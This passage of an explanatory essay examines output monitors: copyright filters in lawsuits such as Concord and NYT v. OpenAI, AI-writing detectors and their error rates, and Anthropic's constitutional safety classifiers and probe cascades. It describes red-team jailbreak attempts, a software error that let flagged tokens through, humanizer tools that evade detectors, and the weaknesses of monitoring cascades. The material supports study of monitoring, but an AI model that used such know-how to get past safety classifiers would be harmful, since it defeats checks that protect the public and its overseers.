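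The filter therefore helped Anthropic even though nobody had measured its recall in court. The authors chose not to complain about outputs, but that is weak evidence that the filter caught everything, and tests by Ahmed and colleagues later that summer suggest that such safeguards had gaps.

Ahmed and colleagues point out that the plaintiffs in *Bartz* and in *Kadrey v. Meta*, the other early ruling for an AI company, offered no compelling evidence that the models could reproduce their books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce *Harry Potter* but not the Richard Kadrey novel that Lemley and Cooper describe. A plaintiff whose book the model had memorized might have given the judge much stronger evidence.

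In *Concord v. Anthropic*, a case about song lyrics, Judge Eumi Lee approved an agreement in January 2025 that requires Anthropic to keep its existing guardrails against reproducing the music publishers' lyrics and to apply them to new models and products. Anthropic may change how the guardrails work as long as they do not become materially less effective. If the publishers find that lyrics are getting through, they can notify Anthropic, which must investigate and respond.

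The agreement sets no match length or minimum recall. It relies on the publishers to find the filter's mistakes. This is sensible for false negatives, because the publishers know their songs and have a reason to look. The agreement gives nobody the same incentive to report false positives, such as a refusal to quote one line in a review.

The agreement did not end the lawsuit. In March 2026 the publishers asked the judge to rule that Anthropic had infringed the lyrics of 499 songs both in training and in Claude's outputs, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Anthropic replied that whoever prompts Claude is the direct infringer, that the publishers' own agents had prompted many of the outputs in question, and that the company had strengthened its guardrails over time (PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against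 the music publishers* (2026) summarises the filing).

The second argument depends on the difference between extraction and regurgitation. If only the publishers' investigators obtained the lyrics, the outputs show that the model can reproduce them, but not how often ordinary users receive a copy. The investigators' results still help measure the filter's recall, since lyrics that the filter missed in their tests may also reach other users.

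Judge Lee seemed open to the idea that "mash-up" lyrics, in which Claude mixes material from several songs, might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at another hearing she complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of outputs in dispute. Mash-ups are also hard for a text matcher to classify, because it may find several short matches and no long one. The court had not ruled by late October 2026. In what appears to be a separate suit, a judge dismissed claims over more than 20,000 songs but allowed the publishers to amend them, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

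### Copies in 20 million chats

The lawsuit by The New York Times and other news publishers has produced an estimate of how often a chatbot reproduces particular protected works in real use, which research on output monitors has mostly lacked. OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 verbatim copies, according to OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026). The publishers' experts also ran searches, and the table gives all the rates as OpenAI reports them, with the number of copies each would imply in a billion conversations.

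| Whose expert searched | Verbatim copies as a share of conversations | Copies per billion conversations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.00012% | 1,200 |
| The Times and the Daily News group | 0.00011% | 1,100 |
| Ziff Davis | 0.00002% | 200 |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.000008% | 80 |
| The Intercept | 0.000002% | 20 |

At the last rate, 20 million conversations would contain less than half a copy on average, so The Intercept's expert must have searched a larger set. Even the rate from OpenAI's count is uncertain, because chance alone could produce 24 copies at any true rate from roughly 800 to 1,800 per billion.

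The longest copies were 29 and 43 words, or roughly 170 and 260 characters at about six characters a word, including spaces. Microsoft's 200-character limit for news articles would therefore stop the 43-word copy but might let the 29-word copy through.

At the rate that OpenAI's expert found, a monitor that catches 90% of copies and wrongly flags one conversation in 10,000 would raise about 1,080 correct flags and 100,000 false ones in a billion conversations. Its precision would be about 1%. For half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one conversation in a million. Exact matching against a list of known articles might achieve this if the matches were long enough and the program ignored text that the user had pasted in. It would probably be much harder to achieve with a classifier that has no source text to compare.

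OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for articles and says it uses other safeguards, which may explain part of the low rate. The experts' attempts to force copies give a better idea of what the models have memorized. The publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts, along with models and settings that ordinary users don't have, and obtained parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles of three plaintiff groups. On average, they recovered less than 4.4% of the text of each of those articles, according to OpenAI. That suggests the models had memorized only a small share of the articles. But The Times alone is suing over about six million articles, so even 2% would mean more than 100,000 with some recoverable text.

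All these figures come from a party to the case, and the publishers dispute the evidence behind them. In a motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI made billions of conversations unsearchable by deleting or compressing them, and forced the publishers to accept the sample of 20 million. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they also accuse the company of concealing for two years that it had tools to search training data and outputs for their content. If OpenAI had such tools, it could have measured how often its outputs reproduced that content long before the court ordered it to hand over the chats.

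The publishers' expert estimated in July 2025 that 0.001% to 0.006% of the sampled chats would contain relevant information, according to a letter from OpenAI (2025). That would be 200 to 1,200 conversations. But "relevant" presumably covers more than verbatim copies, so finding only 24 doesn't mean the estimate was wrong.

OpenAI's expert also looked at all 68 alleged copies that the parties' first reports had found in 108 million conversations. He concluded that in 63 of them the user could easily have seen where the text came from, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. His conclusion is relevant to a separate claim that OpenAI removed copyright notices. Unlike in a plagiarism case, naming the source does not by itself excuse the copying, so a copyright monitor can't let every attributed passage through.

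The publishers also use text matching to show that their articles were in OpenAI's training data. The Times and the Daily News group want the judge to rule only on articles that pass two tests. At least 80% of the article's three-word sequences must appear in OpenAI's copy, and the two texts must share a run of 16 words. Quotations don't count. Ziff Davis accepts a revised version if at least 80% of the words in one text occur in the other and the shared words make up more than half of the distinct words in the two texts combined. A jury would decide about articles below these thresholds.

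This is a better use of a threshold than India's penalty bands. If the score is high, the publishers can ask for a ruling without a trial; otherwise, the case goes to people who can read the texts. The judge must still decide whether the copying was lawful.

The publishers were still waiting for a ruling as of 2 November 2026, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). That ruling may not settle much about ChatGPT's outputs, because the publishers' motion against OpenAI covers only training (PayAuthors, *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion*, 2026). The publishers have asked for judgment on outputs only against Microsoft, and consider the same question about OpenAI premature until the court decides on sanctions.

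### A copy inside the model

A German court has gone further than the American ones. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians, in a case about OpenAI's use of German song lyrics. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics in response to simple prompts. The court found that these outputs infringed copyright, and that memorizing the lyrics in the model's weights was itself reproduction.

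Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, summarise two more parts of the ruling. EU law allows companies to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the owner has objected, but the court held that this exception covers preparing data and not memorization. It also held OpenAI, not the user, responsible for the outputs because the company controls the model's design and training data. Anthropic argues the opposite in the American lyrics case.

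Under the Munich court's reasoning, a perfect output filter would stop the lyrics from reaching users, but storing them in the model would still be infringement. A company would have to license the lyrics, keep them out of training, or remove them from the trained model. Removing them is difficult without damaging the model, as Wei, Shi and colleagues found when they compared defences.

The ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues published their study in January 2026. In July the same court ruled for GEMA again, this time against the music generator Suno, over hits such as "Atemlos" and "Forever Young" (n-tv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026)). The court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also store a work in altered form, according to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026). The English High Court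 had taken the opposite view in November 2025, holding that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs.

### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, deals with outputs more directly. It is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's requirement to have a copyright policy. In its copyright chapter, signatories promise "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. They must also forbid infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, warn against them in the documentation.

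The promise applies whether a company uses the model in its own product or supplies it to another firm, so a developer cannot leave all the filtering to its customers. The promise is harder to keep for models with downloadable weights, because anyone who runs a copy can leave out the filter. For those models, safeguards would have to work during training, for example by removing repeated texts from the data.

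The code does not specify how long a match may be, how many copies a safeguard must catch, or how many legitimate answers it may block. The word "proportionate" presumably allows a small developer to do less than a large one. Signatories must also name a contact to whom copyright holders can complain, so the code, like the agreement over lyrics, relies partly on outsiders to find failures.

Meta declined to sign the code in July 2025, and xAI, the developer of Grok, said it would sign only the chapter on safety and security, which does not include these promises. Signing does not protect a company from copyright claims, because the courts still decide what infringes. A developer could meet the code's commitment with a good output filter and still lose a copyright case in Munich over what its model contains.

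### Should memorization decide copyright cases?

The courts in Munich and London disagreed about whether a model that has memorized a work is a copy of it under copyright law, and researchers are divided too. The law professor James Grimmelmann and A. Feder Cooper, a co-author of several of the measurement studies, argue that it is. The US Copyright Office holds a similar view, because the weights are fixed in a tangible medium. Lemley and Cooper point out that, on this view, anyone who downloads such a model to a company server makes another copy of the work, even if nobody ever asks the model for it.

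Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, object that memorization is neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement. They compare a model to an encrypted PDF that nobody has the key to. The file contains all the information in the work but arguably isn't a copy, because nobody can read the work from it. A researcher who extracts text from a model also contributes knowledge and effort, often supplying the beginning of the passage they want. Haviv and colleagues would judge the outputs instead, and ask whether they resemble protected expression, whether they do so across different prompts, and whether the model might have produced them without access to the work.

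Their point about prior knowledge is good for tests that supply 50 tokens and look for the next 50. It is weaker for the *Harry Potter* results, because a sentence or two from the opening can't contain the 9,070 consecutive words that Gemini added. For that book, the model is much more like an ordinary PDF than an encrypted one.

Lemley and Cooper take a position between the two. They expect American courts to treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if users can easily extract it, although they find this unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these cases, including Anthropic in *Bartz*, but had no clients as of July 2026. Measurements would matter a great deal under this test. Gemini 2.5 Pro might count as containing *Harry Potter*, while a model that produces a paragraph once in a thousand tries probably wouldn't count as containing it.

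Haviv and colleagues' strongest point for filter design is that copyright protects some works more broadly than others. A news article that mostly reports facts has thin protection, which covers only identical or nearly identical copies, so a text matcher suits it well. The judge in the New York Times case has held that outputs do not infringe merely because they share facts with an article, so copyright gives no reason to block a plain summary of the news.

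Copyright protects a novel broadly and can extend to its characters and plot structure. A model could therefore infringe by retelling a chapter in new words, which a text matcher would not detect. If the model instead recited all of *Frankenstein*, whose copyright has expired, a text matcher with the book in its reference corpus would flag every page. Near-verbatim recall would be 0% for the retelling, which could infringe, and 100% for the recitation, which would not.

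Scharrenberg and Sun tried to measure the broader kind of similarity. They had a language model compare texts on features such as narrative voice, characters and plot, and consider exceptions such as parody and quotation. Training Llama 3.2 models on translated historical Dutch books made their writing more like those books on every feature relevant to infringement. Making the models forget the books reduced the similarity but did not remove it.

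But the models already showed some similarity in style before this training. Their earlier training data may have included the works, or the judging model may have counted common literary habits as resemblance. If it did, a filter based on these scores would block stories that merely share those habits. Scharrenberg and Sun say that legal experts still need to check how the scores relate to infringement. For now, such a tool is better suited to choosing which outputs a lawyer should read than to blocking them automatically.

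## AI-writing detectors: a score with no source to show

A plagiarism report shows a student's paragraph next to its source, so teacher and student can both see what matched. Since 2023, many universities have also used AI-writing detectors, which estimate from a text's style whether a language model wrote it. Most of what a model writes is new, so there is usually no source to show next to the essay. The teacher gets only a percentage, perhaps with some sentences highlighted, and an innocent student has no specific evidence to dispute.

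In *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, Goldbach (2026) recalls that during his decade of building plagiarism checkers, nobody could argue with "a matched sentence and a publication date". He now sells software that tracks how students write, so he has a commercial reason to criticize AI-writing detectors, but he is right that they offer no such evidence.

### How a detector arrives at its score

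Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. They take the probability that a language model gives each of the text's N tokens and combine these into a figure called perplexity:

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N)

If four successive tokens have probabilities of 50%, 25%, 50% and 25%, the perplexity is 2.8, as if the model had been choosing among about three equally likely tokens each time. With probabilities of 10%, 2%, 10% and 2%, it is 22. Language models mostly write likely words, so a low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text. But people with a small vocabulary also write predictably, and a famous speech the model has memorized has a very low perplexity even though a person wrote it.

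Other detectors are classifiers trained on many texts by people and by language models. They give a new text a score, usually between 0 and 1. The patterns they learn are spread across many parameters, so even their developers can rarely explain a particular flag in a way a student could check.

### The detectors of 2023

The best-known evidence against detectors comes from Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written, but almost none of the American essays.

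The two groups differed in more than their first language, but a second experiment supports the explanation that plain vocabulary made the detectors more likely to flag an essay. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, the detectors flagged more of them. When it enriched the word choice in the TOEFL essays, they flagged far fewer, so a student could use AI to make an essay less likely to be flagged as AI-written.

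All seven detectors flagged 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a later account by Liang. If their errors had been independent, all seven would have flagged about three essays. A second detector's agreement with the first is therefore much weaker confirmation than it seems, because both may be reacting to the same plain style.

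In *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* (2023), Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues tested 14 detectors, including Turnitin's. None reached 80% accuracy. Most of their errors were classifying AI text as human-written, and their accuracy fell when the AI text was reworded.

Turnitin released its detector in April 2023, claiming a false positive rate of 1%. Vanderbilt University (2023) switched it off that August. The university had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022, and at that rate the detector would have wrongly labelled 750 of them as partly AI-written. Almost all of those papers predate ChatGPT, so it is fair to apply the false positive rate to the full total. Vanderbilt also complained that Turnitin gave customers less than a day's notice, no way to disable the feature at first, and no detailed account of how it worked.

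These results describe software that is now three years old, but people still cite them as if they were current. Goldbach, for example, cited the 61% figure in November 2026 without saying when the test took place.

### Lower error rates since 2025

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors and an older open one, RoBERTa. They took 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020, including news articles, reviews, résumés and excerpts from novels, and had four language models write a counterpart to each. The table shows the results at a threshold of 0.5. The last column applies the false positive rates to 75,000 human-written papers, the number in Vanderbilt's calculation.

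| Detector | False positive rate | AI passages missed, depending on the model | Wrongful flags in 75,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3% to 2.7% | 0 |
| OriginalityAI | 0.11% | 2.7% to 37.3% | about 80 |
| GPTZero | 0.71% | 0.3% to 2.9% | about 530 |
| RoBERTa | 95% | 0.5% to 1.8% | about 71,000 |

Pangram's measured rate was zero, but its true rate could be as high as about 0.15%, or some 110 papers. Half of the passages came from novels and none came from student essays. All of them came from public collections, which the detectors' developers may have used for training.

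*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) fills part of this gap with a test of GPTZero on the essays of 7,462 applicants to an American master's programme between 2020 and 2025. GPTZero flagged virtually no essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have played much part, but by 2025 it flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants. The researchers counted only high-confidence flags, and found no sign that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants or people who had taken an English test more often than others. This is good evidence that the bias of 2023 has shrunk a lot in at least one product, although GPTZero gave the researchers free access to its service.

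Two smaller tests gave similar results. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human-written texts. Despite its title, *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) found no false positives from either detector among 306 scholarly abstracts from 2013 to 2015.

The high base rate of AI writing also makes a detector's flags more likely to be correct. Turnitin reported some AI writing in 53.6% of Australian university submissions between October 2025 and April 2026, according to InDaily's *More than half of university assignments use AI. How should unis respond?* (2026), though that figure includes the errors of Turnitin's own detector. Even if only 10% of Vanderbilt's 75,000 papers were AI-written, a detector that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise 6,750 correct flags and 675 false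 ones, a precision of 91%. But the university could not tell from the reports which 675 flags were wrong.

### Short, edited and reworded text

Very short texts contain less evidence for a detector to use. On passages under 50 words, Jabarian and Imas found false positive rates of up to 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero, depending on the type of text. GPTZero missed 44% of the short news passages by Claude Opus 4 and Pangram missed 22%, though these two figures seem to be based on only nine passages.

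Text that a person wrote and a model edited is a harder problem. Karr and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of 642 abstracts, including the 306 old ones. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited versions of old abstracts and 80% of those of recent ones; GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. The researchers treat this editing as a stand-in for permitted help with language, but they prompted the model to rewrite the text, not just correct its grammar. A detector that flags the model's wording is working as intended. But its score doesn't show what a teacher allowed or whose ideas an essay contains, which determine whether the student broke a rule.

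The recent abstracts also show that a flag is hard to interpret when nobody knows whether a person or an AI wrote the text. Pangram flagged 27% of the unaltered theology abstracts and 2% of the unaltered chemistry abstracts. Karr and colleagues suspect that long and academic words raise the scores. But neither detector flagged any theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015, when theologians surely used long words too. More use of AI seems the likelier explanation, but only the people who wrote the abstracts could say whether it is right.

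People who want to hide AI use can buy "humanizers", programs that reword AI text to get it past detectors. How well they work depends heavily on the program. In the 2025 test, Pangram still caught nearly all of the longer passages reworded by StealthGPT, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most cases. A year later, both detectors missed more than 96% of the AI-written abstracts reworded by Undetectable AI. Karr and colleagues didn't check whether the reworded abstracts still made sense.

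Open detectors are weaker. Two of them, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, caught 91% to 94% of text straight from a model on the ARB benchmark, at a 1% false positive rate. They caught only 15% to 31% of human text that a model had rewritten, according to *Humanized but Still True?* (2026). In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), however, light rewording by a small model left extra traces and made ChatGPT's text easier to detect. Heavier rewording then cut one detector's recall from 99.5% to 67.5%.

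A university could try to undo such disguises by paraphrasing every essay itself and scoring the result. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested this on 100 human and 100 machine texts with Fast-DetectGPT. The chance that a machine text scored higher than a human one fell from 95% to 81%, because the paraphrases mostly carried the style of the paraphrasing program.

### The Australian Catholic University

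In 2024 the Australian Catholic University (ACU) recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct, about 90% related to AI, according to internal documents that Bergin (2025) describes in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*. Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, called the figures "substantially overstated" but did not give corrected ones. She said the university had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and about half of the confirmed breaches involved AI.

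These numbers are hard to reconcile. If 90% of 6,000 referrals concerned AI, only 600 concerned anything else. So if half of the confirmed breaches had nothing to do with AI, there were at most 1,200 confirmed breaches in all. Another 1,500 referrals were dismissed. Either more than half of the 6,000 ended in some other way, perhaps with a milder finding of "poor academic practice", or the internal figures are too high, as Broadley says. The number of students the university wrongly accused remains unknown, because it declined to give one and a dismissal may only mean that the evidence was weak.

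The Australian Catholic University (2024) told staff in a notice that Turnitin's AI indicator could not be the sole evidence for an allegation, and that the university would dismiss cases without other indications. Broadley said it dismissed such cases immediately. But emails and documents obtained by Bergin's employer, the broadcaster ABC, indicate that the university regularly relied on the Turnitin report alone.

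Students described what happened when they contested a score. A paramedic student whose essay Turnitin had rated 84% AI-written asked for further evidence and received the same essay without the highlighting. Academic integrity officers asked students for handwritten notes and internet search histories, a practice the university says it has ended. The university took six months to clear a nursing student. Her transcript was marked "results withheld" during that time, and she believes she missed out on a graduate job because of it.

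The Australian Catholic University (2025) switched off the AI-writing indicator on 17 March 2025 but kept the similarity report. Students continued to complain about accusations, so part of the problem was how the university handled suspicion, whatever its source.

### What judges have checked

In January 2026 a New York trial court ruled for Orion Newby, a student with autism whom Adelphi University had accused of using AI for a history essay. Turnitin had scored the essay 100%, and his professor thought it didn't sound like him or like any college student. Newby said he had worked with a tutor, and he submitted results from two other detectors that rated the essay human-written. The university had found him responsible, ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop and rejected his appeal.

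Judge Randy Sue Marber annulled the finding as "without valid basis and devoid of reason". Her decision, published by FindLaw as *Newby v. Adelphi University*, rests on how Adelphi treated Newby. The professor had later written an email that weakened his own accusation. Adelphi didn't give Newby the adviser its rules promised, and the official who had decided the case also decided the appeal and ignored the results from the two other detectors. Adelphi maintained that Turnitin's detector was accurate, but Marber did not rule on that. Newsday reports that Newby's family spent a six-figure sum on the case.

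One detector gave a score of 100% and others gave 0%, and the court had no way to check any of them. A Dutch case from the summer of 2026 went differently because the judge could check the evidence. A student in Groningen had let ChatGPT reorganise his reference list, which introduced errors. The examination board also found three references in the text that were missing from the list, and concluded that AI had invented them. The judge at the Council of State searched for the three sources himself and found them all, according to Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (2026). He cleared the student, though two others lost their cases.

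Invented references can also count against a student. A Dubai court pointed to fabricated references when it upheld a master's student's dismissal over an AI-written thesis, as Ali reports in *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master's programme*. Both sides can check whether a reference exists, just as they can check a plagiarism match.

### Should a score count against anyone?

In *Heads we win, tails you lose*, Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026) argue that universities should not use detectors at all. They write that nobody can test a detector under real conditions, because the true origin of students' texts is unknown. In their view, looking for telltale phrases, running more detectors or comparing the essay with the student's earlier work only adds confirmation bias. They also argue that a score cannot meet the balance of probabilities, the standard of proof in misconduct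 cases. *AI Detection Tools in Higher Education* (2026) likewise found no justification for using detectors' results as evidence of misconduct.

Every university has essays from before November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and can run a detector on them to see how often it wrongly flags human writing. Isley and colleagues used texts from before that date to show that GPTZero rarely does. Such a test can't measure how often a detector wrongly flags people who write today, some of whom may have picked up a chatbot's habits, but it gives a university a much better estimate than a vendor's claim.

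The probability that a flag is correct can be high, as in the example with 75,000 papers, where it was 91%. But a university that treated each flag as proof would still punish the 675 innocent authors who were flagged, and none of them could point to an error in the report. By contrast, a student flagged by a plagiarism checker can show that the passage was a quotation.

The case for detectors is strongest when a score leads only to a conversation. Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution first decide which false positive rate it can accept and then set the threshold to match. With a cap of 0.5%, Pangram still caught nearly all the AI text in their test. Turnitin describes its product as one tool among several. Teachers also suspect AI use without software, but less accurately than detectors do. Isley and colleagues asked admissions staff to judge essays. The staff rated an essay that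 GPTZero had called AI-written as more suspicious than one it had called human about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also gave lower marks to essays they suspected.

An inquiry burdens the student, as the six-month wait at ACU shows, and a teacher who has seen a score of 100% may let it influence how they judge the other evidence, a form of automation bias. The fairest arrangement is probably for the university to test the detector on its own old essays, use a score to prompt a question to the student, and then decide the case without the score, on evidence that the student can inspect and answer.

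Drafts are usually suggested as such evidence, and Goldbach argues that a paraphrasing tool can't fake them. A chatbot can presumably write a clumsy first draft on request, so drafts aren't proof either. But a student who wrote them can at least explain why the argument changed between two versions. A university that wants to rely on drafts has to tell students, before they start writing, to keep them.

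## Safety classifiers that screen model outputs and actions

AI companies also use classifiers to screen what their own models write and do. Some block dangerous content, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon, and others stop AI agents from deleting files or leaking data. The company has to describe what it wants to block and train a program to recognise it, because a model can explain a dangerous procedure in words that nobody has written before, which a text matcher would miss.

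### Training a classifier from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic tries to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The method starts with a "constitution", here a list of plain-English rules naming forbidden and permitted subjects. For example, the rules for chemical weapons forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals but permit explanations of high-school chemistry. Without the permitted subjects, the classifier would block too many innocent questions.

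A language model without safety training then writes questions and answers on these subjects. Programs translate and paraphrase the examples and combine them with known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The researchers train the classifiers on these examples and a pool of harmless text. To cover a new danger, they can add a rule and generate more examples, whereas a plagiarism vendor would add documents to its corpus.

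A classifier that has seen many paraphrases of the same instructions may recognise a rewording that would get past a text matcher.

One classifier reads the user's prompt, and a second checks the answer while the model writes it. After every token, the second classifier estimates the probability that the finished answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer. Suppose the threshold is 50%, and the estimate is 2% after an opening paragraph on household chemicals, 15% after the first mention of a nerve agent and 70% when the instructions for making it begin. The system stops the answer at that point, so the user doesn't see the rest of the instructions.

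Waiting for the complete answer would probably make the check more accurate, but it would delay every user. If the system checks earlier, it can't take back words it has already shown, and one high estimate is enough to cut off an acceptable answer.

### The first version

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype for rewards of up to $15,000. About 183 actively participated, spent an estimated 4,720 hours and submitted 113 reports. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would work on all ten forbidden questions. No submitted jailbreak produced answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. One initially appeared to succeed because a software error let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

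The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable. The researchers then trained smaller classifiers with a longer list of permitted subjects. These refused about 1.7% of ordinary traffic when their rules covered all four kinds of weapon. A version covering only chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It stopped over 95% of attacks in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model's safety training alone.

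The 0.38-point increase amounts to about 19 of 5,000 conversations, so chance gives it a range of roughly 0.2 to 0.6. The increase was larger for chemistry questions, so chemistry students would notice it more than most users. The 95% figure was measured on attacks that a program assembled from known techniques. Some of these techniques were absent from the training data, but a person who invents a new one might still succeed more often.

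### A cheaper version

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that some harmful answers look harmless to a classifier that can't see the prompt. They replaced their two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the prompt and answer together. It was harder to get past but took 50% more compute to run, so they added a first check that uses less compute and selects which exchanges to pass on to it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) credits work on object detection from 2001 with showing that the first layer of such a cascade can quickly reject most of the negative examples with little compute.

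In the final version, the first check is a linear probe. To write each token, a model computes a large set of internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation (a) by a learned weight (w), adds up the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b)

Here b is a learned constant, and σ is the function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on the model Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many. The system averages the probe's output over recent tokens so that a single odd word doesn't stop an answer.

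When the probe's score is high enough, a stronger classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 evaluates the exchange, and the system combines both results with nearly equal weight. The researchers ran this version on real traffic for a month from 1 December 2025, without letting it affect users. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of all traffic.

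The table compares the four systems in the 2026 study. Here, "serious weakness" means an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Cost relative to the first row | Real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
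| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The clearest gain is in compute. If the system in the first row adds the 23.7% to inference compute that Sharma and colleagues measured, the system in the last row adds less than 1%.

The improvement in refusals is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%, and two of the systems in the table refused less than the final one.

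The last column is also based on small numbers. At the rate in the first row, testers would have found an average of about 3.7 weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, and they would have found one or none by chance about 12% of the time. Still, the testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system, and nobody found an attack that worked on all eight questions.

### Ten million exchanges

Suppose 100 of ten million exchanges are harmful. The first stage of a cascade has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 2%, and the second has the same recall and a false positive rate of 1%.

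| | Harmful exchanges flagged (of 100) | Innocent exchanges flagged (of 9,999,900) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 95 | about 200,000 | 0.05% |
| Both stages, independent errors | 90 | about 2,000 | 4.3% |
| Second stage alone, on all traffic | 95 | about 100,000 | 0.09% |

The second stage screens only 2% of the traffic. The cascade raises far fewer false flags than either stage would alone, but 22 of every 23 flags are still false.

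The second row assumes that the second stage is no more likely to flag an innocent exchange if the first stage has already flagged it. This is optimistic. Both stages react to the subject, so both may flag a toxicology student's question about nerve agents. If the second stage wrongly flags 10% of the innocent exchanges it receives, instead of 1%, about 20,000 false flags remain and precision falls to 0.4%. In the worst case, all 100,000 innocent exchanges that the second stage would flag on its own are among the 200,000 that the first stage flags. The first stage then saves computing but removes none of the second stage's false flags.

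Correlation between the stages slightly improves recall. A cascade misses a harmful exchange if either stage misses it, so when both stages miss the same five, the cascade catches 95 instead of 90. In the worst case, correlation also adds 98,000 false flags.

A developer can reduce the correlation by giving the stages different evidence. The probe uses the model's activations, while the external classifier uses text. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of these two were less correlated than those of two external classifiers. But they measured this on attempted jailbreaks, so it is weak evidence about false flags on innocent traffic.

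In *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Stefan Axelsson (2000) applies the base-rate argument to intrusion detection, the search for break-ins among the normal activity on a computer system. He concludes that the false alarm rate limits what an intrusion detection system can achieve, and says the effect of a low base rate surprised even him.

For half of its flags to be correct, the cascade could wrongly flag only about 90 of the ten million exchanges, or one in 110,000. If its errors are independent, it wrongly flags one in 5,000.

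Whether a precision of 4% is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. If the system only withholds the answer, it frustrates 22 innocent users for each harmful answer it stops, which may be justified if the harm is a chemical weapon. If it also closed the user's account, the same precision would be indefensible. Human review would help only partly. Reading the flags at a minute each would take about 35 hours, and because so few are correct, reviewers would probably overlook some of those, as Wolfe's volunteers did.

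### Approving an agent's actions

An agent can do harm without writing anything dangerous. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs commands on the user's computer and traditionally asked for permission first. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure had risen to 97% by August. Some users had stopped reviewing requests altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off.

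A high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, since most commands are safe. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they did read some things critically.

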